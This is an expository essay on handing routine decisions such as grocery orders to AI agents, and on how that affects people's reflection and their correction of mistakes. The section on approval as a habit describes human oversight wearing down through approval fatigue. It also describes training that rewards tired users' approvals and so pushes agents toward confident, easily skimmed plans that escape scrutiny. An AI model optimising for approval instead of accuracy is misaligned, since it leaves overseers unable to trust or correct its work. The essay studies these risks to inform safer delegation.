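# Delegating Routine Decisions to AI Agents: Effects on Human Deliberation and the Correction of Mistakes

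## How people correct their decisions, and what an AI agent takes over

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, choosing and taking actions for a person. A chatbot answers a question about flights, while an agent can compare the fares, book the seat and pay for it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The user says what they want, and the agent works out the steps as it goes.

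To delegate a decision is to hand all or part of it to someone or something else while keeping the right to take it back. Routine decisions, such as reorders, bookings, renewals and approvals, are natural candidates because they recur often and each one matters little. Delegating them saves effort, but it also changes how people discover mistakes, because they often learn that a purchase or habit was a bad one by making the choice, living with the result and thinking again. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents weaken this reconsideration, and about how much it would matter if they did. Their disagreement rests on older ideas about how people decide.

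### Settling for good enough

Economists long worked with a model of an ideal chooser who would rarely need correcting. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described this "economic man" as having ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best available option. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, lists what the model requires of choosers. They must know every alternative, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how they will value those consequences now and later, and have one consistent scale for comparing them. Nobody buying a used car or a week's food meets those conditions. Simon's alternative, bounded rationality, assumes that people have limited time, information and computing power.

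Suppose such people come across options one at a time, with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and have some idea, A, of how good an option they ought to find. They take the first option for which v ≥ A and stop searching. Simon called this satisficing. A maximiser would go on searching until the expected gain from one more look only just justified the effort, but Simon pointed out that this requires more estimates from someone who already has too few.

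The standard A changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling in harsher conditions. Satisficing is therefore modestly self-correcting, since a run of disappointing or delightful results changes what a person will accept next time. Simon thought that in the long run this might match the best possible choice, once the time and effort of searching are included.

Satisficing does not show people whether they are pursuing the right goal. In the mid-1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works head saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation head saw it as a place where children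 played with adult guidance. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would achieve, so each judged spending against a smaller goal that he could observe. People do this all the time, usually because they have to, but a person can satisfice competently against the wrong smaller goal and will find out only by stepping back from it.

### Fast answers and the signal to think again

The best-known explanation of what makes someone step back comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which separate fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with two tasks. Recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the room takes no effort, while working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places takes a method and the will to carry it out.

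In the default-interventionist version of the theory, the fast answer comes first. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, summarise Jonathan Evans's 2006 account, in which people engage in analysis only when they detect conflict or uncertainty, and may then endorse the first answer or override it. If they detect neither, the first answer stands without analysis.

Frederick built a three-question test around this idea, the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its most famous item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, since the bat then costs $1.05 and the pair $1.10. Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but that would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The other two items also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines need 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, but the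 tempting answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, but the tempting answer is day 24.

Across 35 studies, Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American university students. A third got nothing right and 17% got everything right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half had a perfect score. Difficulty with arithmetic explains some of the errors, since a person who doubts the tempting answer still has to calculate the right one. It cannot explain all of them, because people do far better on a problem about a banana and a bagel that needs the same algebra but brings no tempting answer to mind.

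Frederick found evidence that the wrong answer comes first in the margins of the test papers, where 10 cents was often crossed out next to 5 cents, and never the reverse. He also asked people how many others would solve the problem. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%, and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were much too high, but the gap between them matters more for correction. The people who had made the mistake thought the problem was easy, so they had no reason to check their answer.

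Many psychologists think this picture is too simple. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that some answers can be reached only through deliberation. Part of his case comes from experiments, described in Dewey's commentary on the article, in which participants must first answer too quickly to deliberate and then get ample time to reconsider and answer again. If correct answers needed slow thought, they should appear only at the later stage, and De Neys argues that the results do not fit that pattern. On this view, intuition is often right, and practice can make it more accurate. Some defenders of dual-process theory reply that they gave up the strict division years ago. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, go further than De Neys. They see little reason to keep the distinction and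 would treat reasoning as one process that weighs several cues.

Thinking longer about a decision does not necessarily correct it. A shopper can spend a long time considering which coffee machine to buy and end up with an excellent argument for the one they already wanted. Shaw and Nave briefly acknowledge this when they list after-the-fact rationalisation among the routes that thinking can take.

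These objections seriously weaken the idea that the mind has two separate systems. The more modest claim that people only sometimes reconsider, and that something has to prompt them to do so, is less affected and is enough for thinking about delegation. Shenhav and Frömer, who study cognitive control, make detecting the need for further thought central to their own account.

### One grocery order, four ways

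Reflective correction means noticing that a decision, habit or aim was mistaken and changing it after thought. It is a loop in which a person chooses, sees the result, feels regret or surprise, and revises. Frederick's puzzles cover only a small part of this loop, because test-takers either catch an error before writing the answer down or never catch it. In ordinary life, regret and surprise prompt people to reconsider, as a feeling of conflict does in the laboratory, but they come days later, with the consequences.

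A household might order its groceries every Sunday night by opening last week's basket, changing a few things and paying. On Thursday, someone finds a bag of spinach rotting in the fridge for the third week running. They could revise the choice by leaving spinach out of the next order, or revise the habit by no longer copying last week's basket. They could also revise the aim behind the purchase, which was to cook five nights a week, by admitting that they cook three and that three is fine.

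People don't always correct their routine decisions. Reordering last week's groceries takes hardly any thought, and a family can throw away spinach for a year without concluding that it buys too much. Any comparison with AI has to use this kind of household as its baseline, rather than an idealized one that carefully reviews its purchases.

An AI that only advises looks at past orders and proposes a list, and the adult fills the basket. In Simon's terms, the AI has taken over much of the search, and perhaps part of the decision about what counts as good enough, but a person still picks each item and knows they did.

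An agent that asks for approval fills the basket itself and presents the household with 42 items for $163 to accept or reject. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that when a tool offers only one output to take or leave, the AI has in effect made the choice. The household still eats the food and finds the slimy spinach on Thursday, but may not connect it with the order someone approved on Sunday.

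When an agent acts alone, the household still sees what arrives in the kitchen, but it does not see a higher delivery fee, a substituted brand or a slow rise in the weekly total unless somebody opens the record. The agent may correct some mistakes itself. If it learns of the waste, it can drop the spinach, possibly sooner than the family would have. It has much less evidence about the five dinners, since the order history looks the same whether the household has given up on cooking or has just had a bad month.

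| Step | Unaided | AI advises | AI asks for approval | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Person | Person, from the AI's suggestions | AI; person accepts or rejects | AI |
| Seeing the result | Person | Person | Person | Person sees the food, and the record only on opening it |
| Noticing regret or surprise | Person | Person | Person, if they link the result to the approval | Person, if they link the result to the agent |
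| Revising the choice | Person | Person | Person or AI | AI, or person by instruction |
| Revising the habit | Person | Person | Person, by changing the instructions | Person, by changing the instructions or ending the delegation |
| Revising the aim | Person | Person | Person | Person |

In principle, then, the household loses the choosing but keeps most of the loop when the agent acts alone. A table cannot show whether people keep noticing and revising once they no longer choose, and that question remains open.

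### Deciding how to decide

People avoided decisions long before they had software to help. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) studied the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid an ordinary choice or make it easier. A second-order decision is the decision to adopt one of these strategies. Someone may follow a rule (never eat dessert) or a presumption that gives way to good reasons (use this shop unless it is closed). They may also keep to a routine, move in small reversible steps, pick arbitrarily (the first cereal on the shelf), or delegate the choice. The Sunday household had already made a second-order decision when it began copying its old baskets.

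Sunstein (2023), in a later chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, sorts the strategies by how much thought they take before and at the moment of choice. Rules are "High-Low" because they take a lot of thought beforehand and very little at the moment of choice. Flipping a coin is "Low-Low". Delegation is typically "Low-High", because the delegator thinks little and somebody else then has to decide. He suggests that a sensible person tries to keep down the sum of the costs of making decisions and the costs of the errors that follow. He warns against taking the sum literally, because decision costs include boredom, anxiety and guilt as well as time, and these have no common unit.

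An AI agent changes this tradeoff. When one spouse leaves the shopping to the other, the other takes on the burden and may resent it, and Sunstein discusses whether that is fair. Nobody in the household takes on that burden if both spouses leave the shopping to an agent. Sunstein acknowledges that delegating to someone who finds the job easy is closer to Low-Low, and a grocery agent looks like an extreme case of that. Because deciding then takes almost no effort, delegation will look worthwhile at almost any tolerable error rate.

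Delegating to an AI agent also resembles hiring an employee. Simon explained that an employer hires a secretary instead of contracting for particular letters because the employer does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which they are. Similarly, a household cannot list next month's purchases in advance, so it subscribes to an agent that will carry out instructions as they come up.

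Such an arrangement creates a problem of control. Sunstein suggests demoting the delegate to an adviser or keeping the power to end the delegation, and he thinks it may be enough that the delegate knows about this power. That knowledge is probably less effective with software, because a caterer who fears losing the contract takes more care and a shopping agent probably doesn't. To keep control, the user therefore has to notice a reason to end the delegation and then end it.

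Delegation also moves correction up a level. Benk and Sokol distinguish among a choice, the strategy for making it, and the goals and criteria that structure the decision. These match the three depths of the spinach problem fairly well. Once an agent does the ordering, the household corrects its standing instruction or its decision to use an agent, and rarely a particular basket. It also has fewer occasions to make these corrections.

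### Offloading and surrender

Cognitive offloading means giving a tool part of a mental task while still judging the result. Shaw and Nave give calculators and satellite navigation as examples, and contrast offloading with what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Two people can therefore use the same tool in the same way but differ in how much thinking they have given up. The distinction is part of Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, which adds AI to intuition and deliberation as a third system that works outside the brain.

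Offloading and surrender can look identical from the outside. Both shoppers accept the basket, and both do well if it is good, so an approval button does not show which of them is still judging. The difference appears when the AI is wrong, because only the person who is still judging has much chance of catching the mistake. Shaw and Nave therefore planted wrong answers in the AI's advice in their experiments. The distinction also does not match the columns of the grocery table. A person can surrender to an AI that only advises, by copying its list every week, and can offload to one that acts alone, by going through the bill each month and changing the instructions when something looks wrong.

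According to Shaw and Nave, surrendering to an AI system may be the best policy available when the system is statistically better than its user. But they are concerned that people may not know when they have deferred, or why. This matters for correction because someone who mistakes the AI's answer for their own reasoning has no particular reason to go back and check the AI.

### What people want to hand over

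*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one randomly chosen task per area. They asked how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 judgments, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest.

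On a scale of how much of a task people would hand over, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and household tasks 2.09. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, with almost a third of respondents answering "none". Responses on personal finance were divided, with 17% willing to hand over the whole task and 19% none of it. The list doesn't include ordering groceries; the closest items are finding recipes and managing subscriptions.

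Of everything the researchers measured, trust was most closely associated with willingness to delegate. One point more trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with an increase of nearly half a point in the amount people would delegate. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Privacy worries varied considerably between areas but had no separate association with willingness to delegate once the model included the other factors. These findings are correlations, and the participants were imagining an agent instead of using one. The sample also leaned in favor of AI, with 62% viewing it positively, and Wheeler and colleagues note that preferences may change once people encounter real errors.

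Every respondent who wanted at least a little AI help described in their own words how the AI should do the task, and 2,156 of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. About two thirds of these asked for help, suggestions or work alongside the AI, and 48% asked the AI to do the job itself; a quarter asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over the important decisions.

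That reading seems a little generous. Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Not mentioning oversight is weak evidence of not wanting it, since nobody asked these people about it directly, and a person who wants to work alongside an AI may take a veto for granted. Still, the people who did ask for oversight mostly wanted it when the choice was being made. Far fewer asked for a way to see afterwards what the agent had done. 3.3% wanted sources, reasons or confirmation of any kind, including a respondent who would let an agent cancel a subscription if it could prove it had done so.

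## The view that delegation weakens reflection

The survey respondents who wanted to approve an agent's choices assumed they could judge those choices. Writers who think delegation weakens reflection doubt this. They worry less that agents will choose badly than that users may become less likely to notice a bad choice and less able to correct it. They give four reasons: people do not doubt a fluent answer, they learn little from the results of choices they did not make, their judgment declines without use, and approving becomes a habit.

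### An answer that raises no doubt

Someone working on the bat-and-ball problem alone may suspect that 10 cents is wrong and think again. Suppose they instead ask an AI system, and it says the ball costs 10 cents and gives a fluent explanation. The reply matches their first thought. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident outputs as authoritative, which makes them less vigilant and weakens the internal signals that would normally lead them to deliberate. The person never considers checking the answer because nothing prompts them to.

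Agents may weaken reflection further. A household whose agent has already filled the shopping basket hasn't drawn up its own list, so it has no initial choices that might conflict with the agent's.

Shaw and Nave build this idea into their Tri-System Theory. System 3, their name for AI reasoning, has four defining properties. It is external, running on machines whose workings the user cannot introspect. It is also automated, data-driven (so gaps and biases in the data affect its answers), and dynamic (it responds to the user and the surroundings in real time).

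In the theory, surrender still begins with a brief intuition. Shaw and Nave also describe a route from question to response called "autopilot", in which the AI's answer becomes the response without any human thinking. An agent that reorders groceries by itself comes closest to autopilot, although their experiments involved people consulting a chatbot about puzzles.

The theory allows for AI that makes people think more. A surprising or awkward answer can prompt deliberation, and an AI system can point out a contradiction in the user's first idea. Reflection should weaken most when the AI works smoothly and gives roughly the answers the user expected, as most people want a shopping assistant to do.

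### Automation bias under a new name?

Researchers were studying much of this long before chatbots. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system poorly when other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports both tendencies in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

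Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender is a broader tendency to stop deliberating. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work in mathematics, adds that generative AI lets a student hand over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, which makes it different from older tools.

It is less clear that the experiments capture surrender. When participants consulted an AI that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender, but this is also the definition of an error of commission. The measure would include a participant who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Deference might also come from System 1 applying a rule of thumb such as "the computer is usually right", in which case two systems would be enough to explain it. Shaw and Nave anticipated this objection and reasoned that feedback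 on each answer should weaken deference if it mainly depended on how accurate the AI seemed. Feedback combined with a bonus did make people override more wrong answers, but many still followed them, which is consistent with either interpretation.

A third system is also an odd category, because accountants and well-informed friends are outside the brain and supply ready-made answers too. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarizing the theory for managers, presents System 3 as influencing today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with brain-teasers are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

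The more useful addition is attention to cases in which nobody makes an error. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who manage diabetes with computing systems, describes one such pattern, cognitive disengagement, in which users keep using a system but less often interpret, check or question its outputs on their own initiative. This can happen through daily repetition even when the system is reliable and people rely on it appropriately. The concept fits a household with a good shopping agent better than automation bias does, and it doesn't require a third system.

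### The operator who stops operating

The argument about feedback and declining skill goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and flight decks. Automatic control had left operators to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge noticed that designers who thought operators unreliable still left them all the tasks the designers did not know how to automate.

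An operator who runs a plant by hand tries an adjustment, sees how the process responds and revises their understanding of it. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that classroom instruction is a poor substitute. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, so those on manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Someone who has only been watching an automated plant has to act on very little information when the alarm sounds.

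Delegating a choice can similarly cut off feedback about a person's own judgment. Someone who picks the cheaper of two coffee machines learns something about their judgment when it breaks. If an agent picked it, they learn only that the machine was unreliable, or perhaps that the agent chooses poorly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

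People can also lose skills they already have. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use and that recalling knowledge efficiently depends on using it often. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal when they are out of practice. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same concerns about AI agents. If agents take most of the simple, routine work, people will step in only for complicated cases and serious failures, and junior staff will lose the tasks they would have learned from.

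Routine decisions may matter more than their stakes suggest, because they are practice for harder ones. Bainbridge argues that "taking away the easy parts" of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult.

Watching the system doesn't make up for this. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A company that installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, then asks a human to judge whether the computer is right, is setting what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Bainbridge also found it ironic that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training their operators.

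The worry about skill loss applies only partly to household decisions. Someone who hasn't bought groceries for a year can presumably still do it, and a family judges what it likes to eat at every dinner. Skill loss is a more serious worry for tasks that depend on learned knowledge, such as comparing insurance policies or reviewing a contract.

### Approval as a habit

Someone with a new agent will probably read its first few proposals closely, find them fine, and read the next ones more quickly. After some months, they press "approve" out of habit when a notification appears. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), on students' use of generative AI, describes a similar process in terms of dual-process theory. Repeated offloading trains a new System 1 response of turning straight to the AI when a problem comes up, and trust in the AI speeds this up. Skimming is also fairly sensible. If an agent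 makes a mistake in 3% of its proposals, a careful reader has to read about 33 of them, on average, to find one.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns to argue against relying on human oversight as it now works. Their objection to keeping a "human in the loop" to catch an agent's errors, as policymakers and companies often propose, is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

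Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent must both get something done and judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for permission, so users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the task itself, which makes them worse at judging the work even when they do pay attention. People who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the knowledge they would need to oversee it.

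Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever users approve work they have not checked well. The paper presents the loop as a possibility, and it is plausible.

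The paper also addresses several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that using them takes attention, which is already running short, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of worn-out users would build their poor judgment into the system.

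Their reply about adaptation is the least convincing, since people have long authorized actions by employees, brokers and spouses without reading every step. The slogan also goes further than the evidence, because several of the studies they cite concern people who used AI to write or answer questions, and overseeing an agent could affect people differently. Their own remedies, which include breaks and regular practice without AI, imply that the decline is avoidable.

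### When deferring is the sensible thing to do

These arguments get much of their force from the possibility that the AI is wrong. In *The Death of Judgment?*, Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, takes up what he considers the harder case, in which the machine's advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. Legal Theory Blog introduces the essay in *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026).

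Deferring to such advice is often rational, but Smith argues that doing so throughout a career may erode the capacities that meaningful human control depends on. Institutions can add to the effect by demanding reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. A benefits officer who follows the system signs a form, while one who overrides it has to write a memo. Kant blamed people's dependence on the guidance of others on a lack of courage. Smith thinks this doesn't fit someone who became dependent through a series of sound decisions, so urging them to think for themselves won't solve the problem. If Smith is right, reminders to "double-check important information" are unlikely to achieve much.

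Smith's reasons for preserving human judgment depend on whose affairs are at stake. People deciding for themselves can weigh the value of taking part in the decision, and may conclude that it is close to zero when choosing detergent. An official deciding for somebody else has less freedom, because the affected person is entitled to a decision by an accountable office. A judge who uses a machine's analysis must therefore adopt it as their own and "not merely sign it". Smith also warns that a system that prepares the record can settle, before any official exercises judgment, which questions come up, and that reviewing outcomes will not reveal this.

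Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, provide what amounts to a mathematical version of Smith's argument. In their model, θ is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. The expected loss from doing a task at skill θ is (1 − θ)². Skill and delegation then change together:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

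dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The person's skill rises as they practice the tasks they keep, and delegation lowers it at a rate that depends on Δ. They delegate more whenever the AI's expected loss is smaller than their own, and κ determines how quickly they adjust.

Someone who always delegates the same share of tasks settles at a single level of skill. With Δ = 2 and a third of tasks delegated, that level is 0.5. If people instead adjust how much they delegate based on results, the outcome depends on where they start. Suppose the AI's skill is also 0.5. A person with skill 0.5 who delegates exactly a third of their tasks stays where they are. If they start by delegating slightly more, they move toward full delegation and no skill, and if they start by delegating slightly less, they move toward full skill and no delegation. Better AI lowers the tipping point, so more people lose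 their skill, and their results can look good for longer while they lose it. As in Smith's account, the person delegates more only while the AI is outperforming them.

Huang and Vishnoi also show that AI can improve performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than it would have been without AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a person without AI keeps improving until they make no errors. Under that assumption, any imperfect AI that takes over all the work will eventually do worse than the person would have done alone. The family that throws away spinach every week is not improving in this way, so this result is less persuasive than the tipping point. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns and have not calibrated it to real behavior.

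### Counting the mistakes that remain

Even if all four mechanisms operate and people correct a far smaller share of an agent's mistakes than of their own, they could still end up with fewer mistakes. If e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that someone later corrects, the share of choices that stay wrong is e(1 − c). In a hypothetical case, a person gets 10% of routine choices wrong and later corrects half of these, which leaves 5% wrong. An agent gets 3% wrong and the person corrects only a tenth of these, which leaves 2.7%.

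The agent and the person leave equally many mistakes when e × 0.9 = 5%, where e is the agent's error rate, so e is about 5.6%. Below that rate, delegating leaves fewer mistakes, even though people correct a much smaller share of the agent's errors than of their own.

| Per 1,000 choices | Mistakes made | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses, corrects half | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent chooses, person corrects a tenth | 30 | 3 | 27 |
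| Agent chooses, person corrects none | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent chooses, person corrects half | 30 | 15 | 15 |

With delegation, the number of remaining mistakes falls from 50 to 27, and even a person who never checked anything would be left with only 30. Corrections fall from 50 to 3, however, so a researcher who counted only those might conclude that delegation had done serious harm. Inattention still does some harm, since 15 mistakes would remain instead of 27 if people corrected the agent's mistakes as readily as their own.

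Weaker correction alone therefore does not show that people are worse off. It matters more when a few mistakes are very costly, which the table does not reflect because it counts the wrong brand of rice and a lapsed insurance policy as one mistake each. Suppose each of the person's 50 remaining mistakes costs $10, for a total of $500. If 26 of the agent's 27 mistakes also cost $10 each, the agent is the worse choice when the last one costs more than $240. Someone who has approved hundreds of sound proposals is also poorly prepared to catch a costly mistake.

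The agent's error rate could also rise when circumstances change. The 3% figure applies to familiar conditions, and if someone in the household develops a nut allergy and nobody tells the agent, the rate could pass 5.6% without anyone noticing. Taking the decisions back may not help much at first if the person is out of practice. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that AI improves what a person and a system achieve together while weakening what the person can do alone. If so, the loss would not show in their joint results.

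The calculation leaves out mistaken aims. An agent can shop perfectly every week for five home-cooked dinners in a household that cooks only three. If it also keeps the spinach from going to waste, it removes a small mistake that might have led someone to question the plan for five dinners. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control could "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend was beyond control.

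## The view that delegation frees people to think

A household that hands its shopping to an agent may make fewer mistakes even if it rarely checks anything, and defenders of delegation think its members may also think better. They argue that choosing detergent takes attention people could use for something else, and that few people thought much about the choice anyway. They also argue that working out what to tell an agent can take more thought than doing the task oneself. Researchers have tested this last claim in several experiments, with conflicting results.

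### Attention is scarce

Herbert Simon made the basic case in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) revisits. Just as a place rich in rabbits soon becomes poor in lettuce, information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The sentence continues, as Jonaityte and Warglien quote it in *Attention and Organizations*, with "a need to allocate that attention efficiently". Someone who spends ten minutes comparing detergents can't use that time to think about something else, which might be trivial or might be whether to change jobs.

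Simon added a test that suits AI agents well. A new information system reduces the demands on the attention of the people around it only if it takes in more information than it sends them. An agent that reads 40 insurance policies and recommends one passes easily, while one that asks for approval six times a day might not. Approvals protect the user, but each one takes some of the attention that delegation was supposed to save. The argument from attention is therefore strongest for agents that act alone, although most of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted to hand over only part of a task.

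Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, applies similar reasoning to everyday life. People have limited "bandwidth" and often know that they lack information or may be biased, so many would rather leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust. Someone who makes this second-order decision may be reflecting more than a person who agonizes over every purchase, because they have considered which decisions deserve their time.

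Sunstein also argues that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic. A government or company that makes people choose when they would rather not is overriding their preference, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". It is fairly mild if people can opt out of choosing, and less so if they can't. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. People can ignore that advice, but an employer who required the practice should explain to them why preventing mistakes is worth the effort.

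According to Sunstein's *Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014), defaults tend to be better when a subject is complex and unfamiliar, because choosing is then hard work and people may err badly. Active choosing has a stronger case when people understand the subject well and their situations differ. By that standard, a mortgage is a better candidate for delegation than dinner, which is a problem for the view that routine decisions should be delegated first. But Sunstein is discussing defaults that a policymaker sets for many people at once. An agent can learn what each household likes, so differences between households are a weaker reason not to delegate.

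The argument also assumes that people can tell in advance which decisions are small. Renewing a gym membership might cost $40 and take a second to approve, but it is also a chance to ask whether one will use the gym. The argument further assumes that people will turn the freed attention to something better, which is an empirical question.

### What a default replaces

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define AI delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced engagement. On that definition, it is close to true by definition that delegation weakens deliberation. They acknowledge, though, that most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and so don't establish that people widely delegate in this strong sense. They also grant that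 AI advice can improve poor decisions, reach people who cannot afford a professional and bring up alternatives that the user would have missed, so whether it does harm depends on what it replaces.

Delegating routine decisions often replaces no deliberation. A household that copied last week's shopping basket every Sunday loses very little reflection when an agent does it instead.

Retirement saving is a weightier decision that many people also never get around to making. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company whose employees originally had to sign up to join its pension plan. In 1998 the company began enrolling new employees automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they opted out. By the middle of 1999, 49% of the employees hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it,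 who had had less time to join. Anyone could leave, so the default arguably did what many people had been meaning to do.

Staying in the plan is weak evidence that employees wanted to be in it, so it is only arguable that the default gave them what they wanted. The inertia that kept half of the earlier employees out of the plan would also keep later ones in it, whatever they wanted. Many new members kept the 3% contribution rate and the cautious fund the company had picked, a combination few employees had chosen for themselves. The default served the general aim of saving, but it left many people saving an amount they had probably never considered.

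Later research also found a smaller effect. *Smaller than We Thought?* (James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine company plans and took account of what employees do after they join, when they change jobs, often withdraw their savings as they leave, and opt out of scheduled increases in their contributions. In the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added about 0.3%. Some of the people who withdrew money presumably needed it, so the default had made them save more than they wanted. Others may have made the kind of short-sighted choice that employers had hoped to prevent.

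The pension studies still support the claim that a default can serve people who would not have deliberated. They give less support to the claim that a default serves those people's considered aims, because it covers only one decision and people keep making the related ones. First-year enrollment made the policy look far more effective than it was. A researcher who counted an agent's good purchases in its first month could overestimate the agent's benefit in the same way.

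### Deciding before the moment comes

Unlike a pension default, which needs no input from the person enrolled, an agent usually needs instructions. Whoever writes them has to think about cases that haven't come up yet, such as what to do if the usual coffee doubles in price. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, tested whether thinking ahead in this way changes how people treat each other.

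Three of the four experiments used two games, and the fourth was a negotiation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, both get nothing. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses. Participants played the games online for 20 tickets in a $30 lottery. Some played directly, and others specified beforehand exactly what a computer agent would do for them.

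| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Deciding directly | Programming an agent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 | partial η² = 0.021 |
| 2 | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% | partial η² = 0.088 |
| 3 | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% | partial η² = 0.034 |
| 4 | 96 | Negotiations ending in agreement | 44% | 23% | r = 0.215 |

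Partial η² is the share of the variation in results associated with one factor, after excluding what the other factors explain. It ranged from about 2% to 9% for these effects, so programming an agent made people only modestly fairer. In the first experiment, however, people offered less when the other player was represented by an agent (6.34 tickets) than when they faced a human (7.27). If the two effects add up, they would roughly cancel if everyone used an agent.

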